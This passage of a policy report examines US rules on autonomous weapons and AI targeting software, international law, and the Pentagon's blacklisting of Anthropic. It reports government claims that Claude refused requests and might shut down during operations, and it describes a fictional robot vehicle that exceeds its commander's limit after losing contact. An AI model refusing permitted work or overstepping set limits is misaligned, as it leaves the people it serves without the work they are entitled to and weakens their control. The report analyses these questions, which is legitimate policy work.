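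The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the earlier version didn't ban them either. It also noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy, although many people believe that US policy requires a person to approve each engagement. The 2023 version classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

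| System | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon, unless one of the exemptions below applies | Required before development and again before fielding |
| Supervised weapon that protects a base or a crewed ship or vehicle from sudden or mass attack, by engaging objects such as missiles | Exempt |
| Supervised weapon that protects deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way | Exempt |
| Weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, on equipment | Exempt |
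| Semi-autonomous weapon with no mode in which it selects its own targets | Exempt |
| Cyber tools, mines, unarmed drones and systems that are not weapons | Outside the directive altogether |

The reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary responsible for research. For the review before fielding, the under secretary responsible for acquisition replaces the one for research. Aegis fits the exemption for crewed ships, but exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

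The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the Pentagon to limit these waivers and carry out its reviews openly. It also noted that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits.

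A weapon's category can depend on how a force operates it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise targets and hunt in groups. The company has marketed them as needing only a supervisor, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided on each attack. If that is right, a force could move such a drone from approval mode to veto mode by changing only its procedures.

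### A launcher found by software

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is hidden in an orchard, and a force has an image-recognition model that can spot it. The force could install the model in a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. An officer sends the munition to search the orchard, and it recognises the launcher and attacks. Because the munition selected the target, it is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review.

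The same model could instead run at headquarters on satellite images. It labels the launcher, and other software puts it at the top of a list and recommends a missile. An officer looks at the screen for ten seconds and approves the strike, and the missile flies to the coordinates. An operator selected the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. The software that found the launcher is not a weapon, so the directive doesn't apply to it. In either case, a farmer may die if the model mistakes a tractor for a launcher.

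The only protection the farmer gains in the second case is the officer's ten seconds. The directive requires the missile to allow for human judgment but sets no standard for the software that informs that judgment. Wood and colleagues warn that the way decision-support software frames a choice can undermine careful thought. Other rules may still apply to the software. For example, Hepworth and colleagues cite a separate Pentagon manual on testing AI-enabled systems. Engineers who built the model into a weapon would also have to meet the directive's testing rules.

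Extending senior review to all such software would be impractical. Engineers changed Maven every 90 days during its development, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not review every new version of a map. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes people or objects to attack, and require a new review when its error rate or purpose changes.

The directive can also be unclear about weapons. It gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after a scout aircraft finds it, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby, or who would be responsible if they hit the wrong ones. It is also unclear how the directive would apply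 to what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI programs plan and carry out several steps in a row.

### Changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the process the services use to decide together what to strike. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from approval mode towards veto mode. The chapter says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying them.

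A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But the official's assurance goes further than Directive 3000.09, and the department could abandon a press statement more easily than a directive.

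In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Just Security, his memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the order on 8 June, so the deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer version than the 2023 text.

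### The law of armed conflict and other international texts

The law of armed conflict applies to the people who attack, whatever tools they use. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

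The officer who approved the missile on the orchard therefore had a legal duty to check the target, even though the software was outside the directive. How much checking is feasible depends on the time and information available. An officer defending a ship may have only seconds, but one who could safely let the launcher go can usually wait. The words "those who plan" may also cover whoever sets the score at which software lists somebody as a target, as Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did in Gaza. Whether a court would treat such a person as a planner is unsettled.

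The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but its main rules on precautions are also customary law, which binds every state. Governments dispute some of the details. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove intent or knowledge, which is difficult when an officer sincerely believed a wrong recommendation.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, has made non-binding recommendations on decision-support systems. It wants the software to help, rather than replace, the people who make the judgments the law requires. This means testing the software, training its users and giving them enough time to question its output.

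More than 50 states, including the US but not China, have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which covers decision support as well as weapons. The states promise to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to train people to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. These promises are political, and no court or inspector can enforce them.

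A United Nations group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2016. By 2025 it had replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. The new phrase is closer to the American standard and just as open to interpretation. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security attributes the lack of one partly to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is. Like Directive 3000.09, the draft covers weapons but not decision-support systems.

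| Text | Who is bound | Covers software that only recommends? | What can be enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and the US armed forces | Not if it is separate from the weapon | Officials can refuse approval and discipline staff, but can also waive the review or rewrite the policy |
| Law of armed conflict | All sides in a war | Yes, through the people who use it | Courts can try individuals |
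| ICRC recommendations | Nobody | Yes | Nothing |
| Political Declaration | Nobody in law | Yes | Nothing |
| UN draft text | Nobody yet | Not directly | Nothing yet |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to limit military use through its contract. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Like Directive 3000.09, its limits did not cover software that recommends targets to an officer.

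After months of negotiation failed, Pete Hegseth announced at the end of February 2026 that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. Such a designation lets the government bar its contractors from using a company's products. Trump also banned Anthropic from the whole government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

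Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Ruling | August 2026: designation unlawful, in retaliation for Anthropic's views | 25 September 2026: designation upheld by two judges to one |
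| Other effects | Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None reported |
| Position in November 2026 | Struck down | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The Washington ruling is enough to cause problems for contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that those who rely on Anthropic's models for government work face legal risk and disruption. Palantir, which has built those models into Maven, may be one of these contractors. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars.

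On 13 October the company asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

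### May a supplier set such limits?

The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses implies that the law should set the limits on a weapon and a company should not add its own. The Pentagon's main practical argument is that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument in his majority opinion, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

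The government also argued that Anthropic could manipulate the software. It dropped its claim that the company could still do so after delivering the government version, but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited times when Claude had supposedly refused the government's requests, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

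Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. More reliable models could resolve the first objection but not the second.

Anthropic argued in court that Congress meant the law for hostile suppliers. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of bad motives. It also argues that he did not give it the notice and chance to reply that Congress required. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to what appears to be an ABC News report reposted by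 Formosa Deportiva.

Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties told the court that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before doing the required review. They warned that companies would stop building safeguards if one the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted. A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

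Neither reported ruling forbids a company from offering its software on limited terms, and the Pentagon can decline to buy it. The Washington case is about whether the Pentagon may also keep its contractors from using the software. That is a much heavier penalty than losing a sale, so Anthropic's opponents need to show that its software is dangerous, not just that its terms are inconvenient.

The argument about refusals is stronger against a model that stops answering during a battle than against a contract that rules out autonomous weapons. Commanders know the contract's limits in advance, so they can plan around them or use another supplier. A refusal during a battle is more like an equipment failure, and the commander may have no replacement. The Pentagon could reasonably demand tests that show when the model refuses and a way to switch to other software, whatever it thinks of the contract.

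The proposed limit on autonomous weapons may have restricted the Pentagon little at the time. By Just Security's reading of the directive, the US has not authorised any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, and there are no reports that it has deployed one. But a president can have the directive rewritten in 90 days, while a contract changes only if both sides agree. Anthropic's limit would therefore have lasted longer than the policy, which is a good reason for the company to want it and for the Pentagon to refuse it. Elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for military policy, though voters can hardly judge a targeting policy that the Pentagon doesn't publish.

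### Thirty seconds to decide

A commander can keep the legal right to approve a strike but have no time to use it. Suppose an armed drone finds a rocket launcher that will disappear into a tunnel in 30 seconds. A minibus has just stopped beside the launcher, and the drone's operator asks the commander whether to fire.

Hepworth and colleagues want the commander to do most of the thinking beforehand. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes a person who supervises a machine closely and can step in, which requires a radio link that an enemy can jam. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which the commander gives a machine a purpose, limits and a list of events it must report, much as a commander using mission command would instruct a subordinate. An earlier version of this idea by Devitt (2023) borrowed from medicine, where patients write down in advance which treatments they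 would accept.

Their example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report if it becomes easier to detect, or if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes it slow down by 2–3%, it carries on and sends a short message. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for permission, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves partway through.

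On a 40-minute journey, the limit would be two minutes and the detour would take 2 minutes 48 seconds, so the vehicle would exceed its limit by 48 seconds to save a life. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as good initiative, but the commander's limit did not hold once the radio failed. For a strike, a force would need limits to hold by default when contact is lost. Under Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact may attack only targets an operator has already selected.

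In the launcher example, the commander might have ordered the drone never to fire near civilian vehicles. If he had foreseen this situation and the drone recognised the minibus, he would not need his 30 seconds. If he had not foreseen it, he would have to decide in the time left, and the drone should hold fire if he didn't answer.

Nobody has tested the idea in the field. Hepworth and colleagues say that the vehicle's abilities are fictional and that turning a commander's intent into something a machine can process remains difficult. In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker thought that machines could only partly meet four principles of mission command, including shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that machines could meet all four, with qualifications on two. They base this partly on how the vehicle behaves in a story they wrote.

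Another proposal would vary who may approve an action with the tempo of the fighting and the risk of escalation. A missile heading for a ship leaves little time, and shooting it down is unlikely to widen the war, so a junior officer or a preset rule could handle it. A strike on a headquarters across a border might start a larger war, but there is usually time for a general or a minister to decide.

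This works less well when an event is both fast and dangerous. On the *Vincennes*, the need for speed was a reason to leave the decision with Captain Rogers, but the political risk was a reason to refer it to his superior, who consented without catching the mistake. In the launcher case, 30 seconds would be too short to brief a minister about the minibus. A force could require the drone to hold fire whenever the right person can't be reached, and accept that some launchers will escape.

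Armed forces already do part of this by routinely sending riskier strikes to more senior officers. No published trial seems to have compared a full scheme of this kind with fixed approval rules. Such a trial would need to include cases in which the risk changes partway through, because someone has to notice the change before authority can move.

CSET's researchers recommend preparing for these decisions by training commanders and operators, certifying that they and their systems are ready, and reporting incidents. These measures would give the commander nothing extra to do in the 30 seconds. They should make him more likely to know, for example, that the software counts people in the open but not people inside vehicles. He could then see why a low estimate of civilian harm was worthless for a full minibus.

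The evidence for these measures is indirect. Patriot's record in 2003 suggests that poor training makes human approval less useful, but it does not show how much difference better training would have made. Certification could do harm if officers, like the West Point cadets, follow advice more readily because someone has vouched for it. A certificate for software like Maven would also need frequent renewal, because updates could make it out of date within months.

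Incident reports could supply the error rates that are missing from nearly every public account of these systems. They would have to include both attacks that killed the wrong people and near misses, such as a strike that a commander stopped when he noticed a minibus. Officers have a reason not to report near misses if they expect the reports to count against them.
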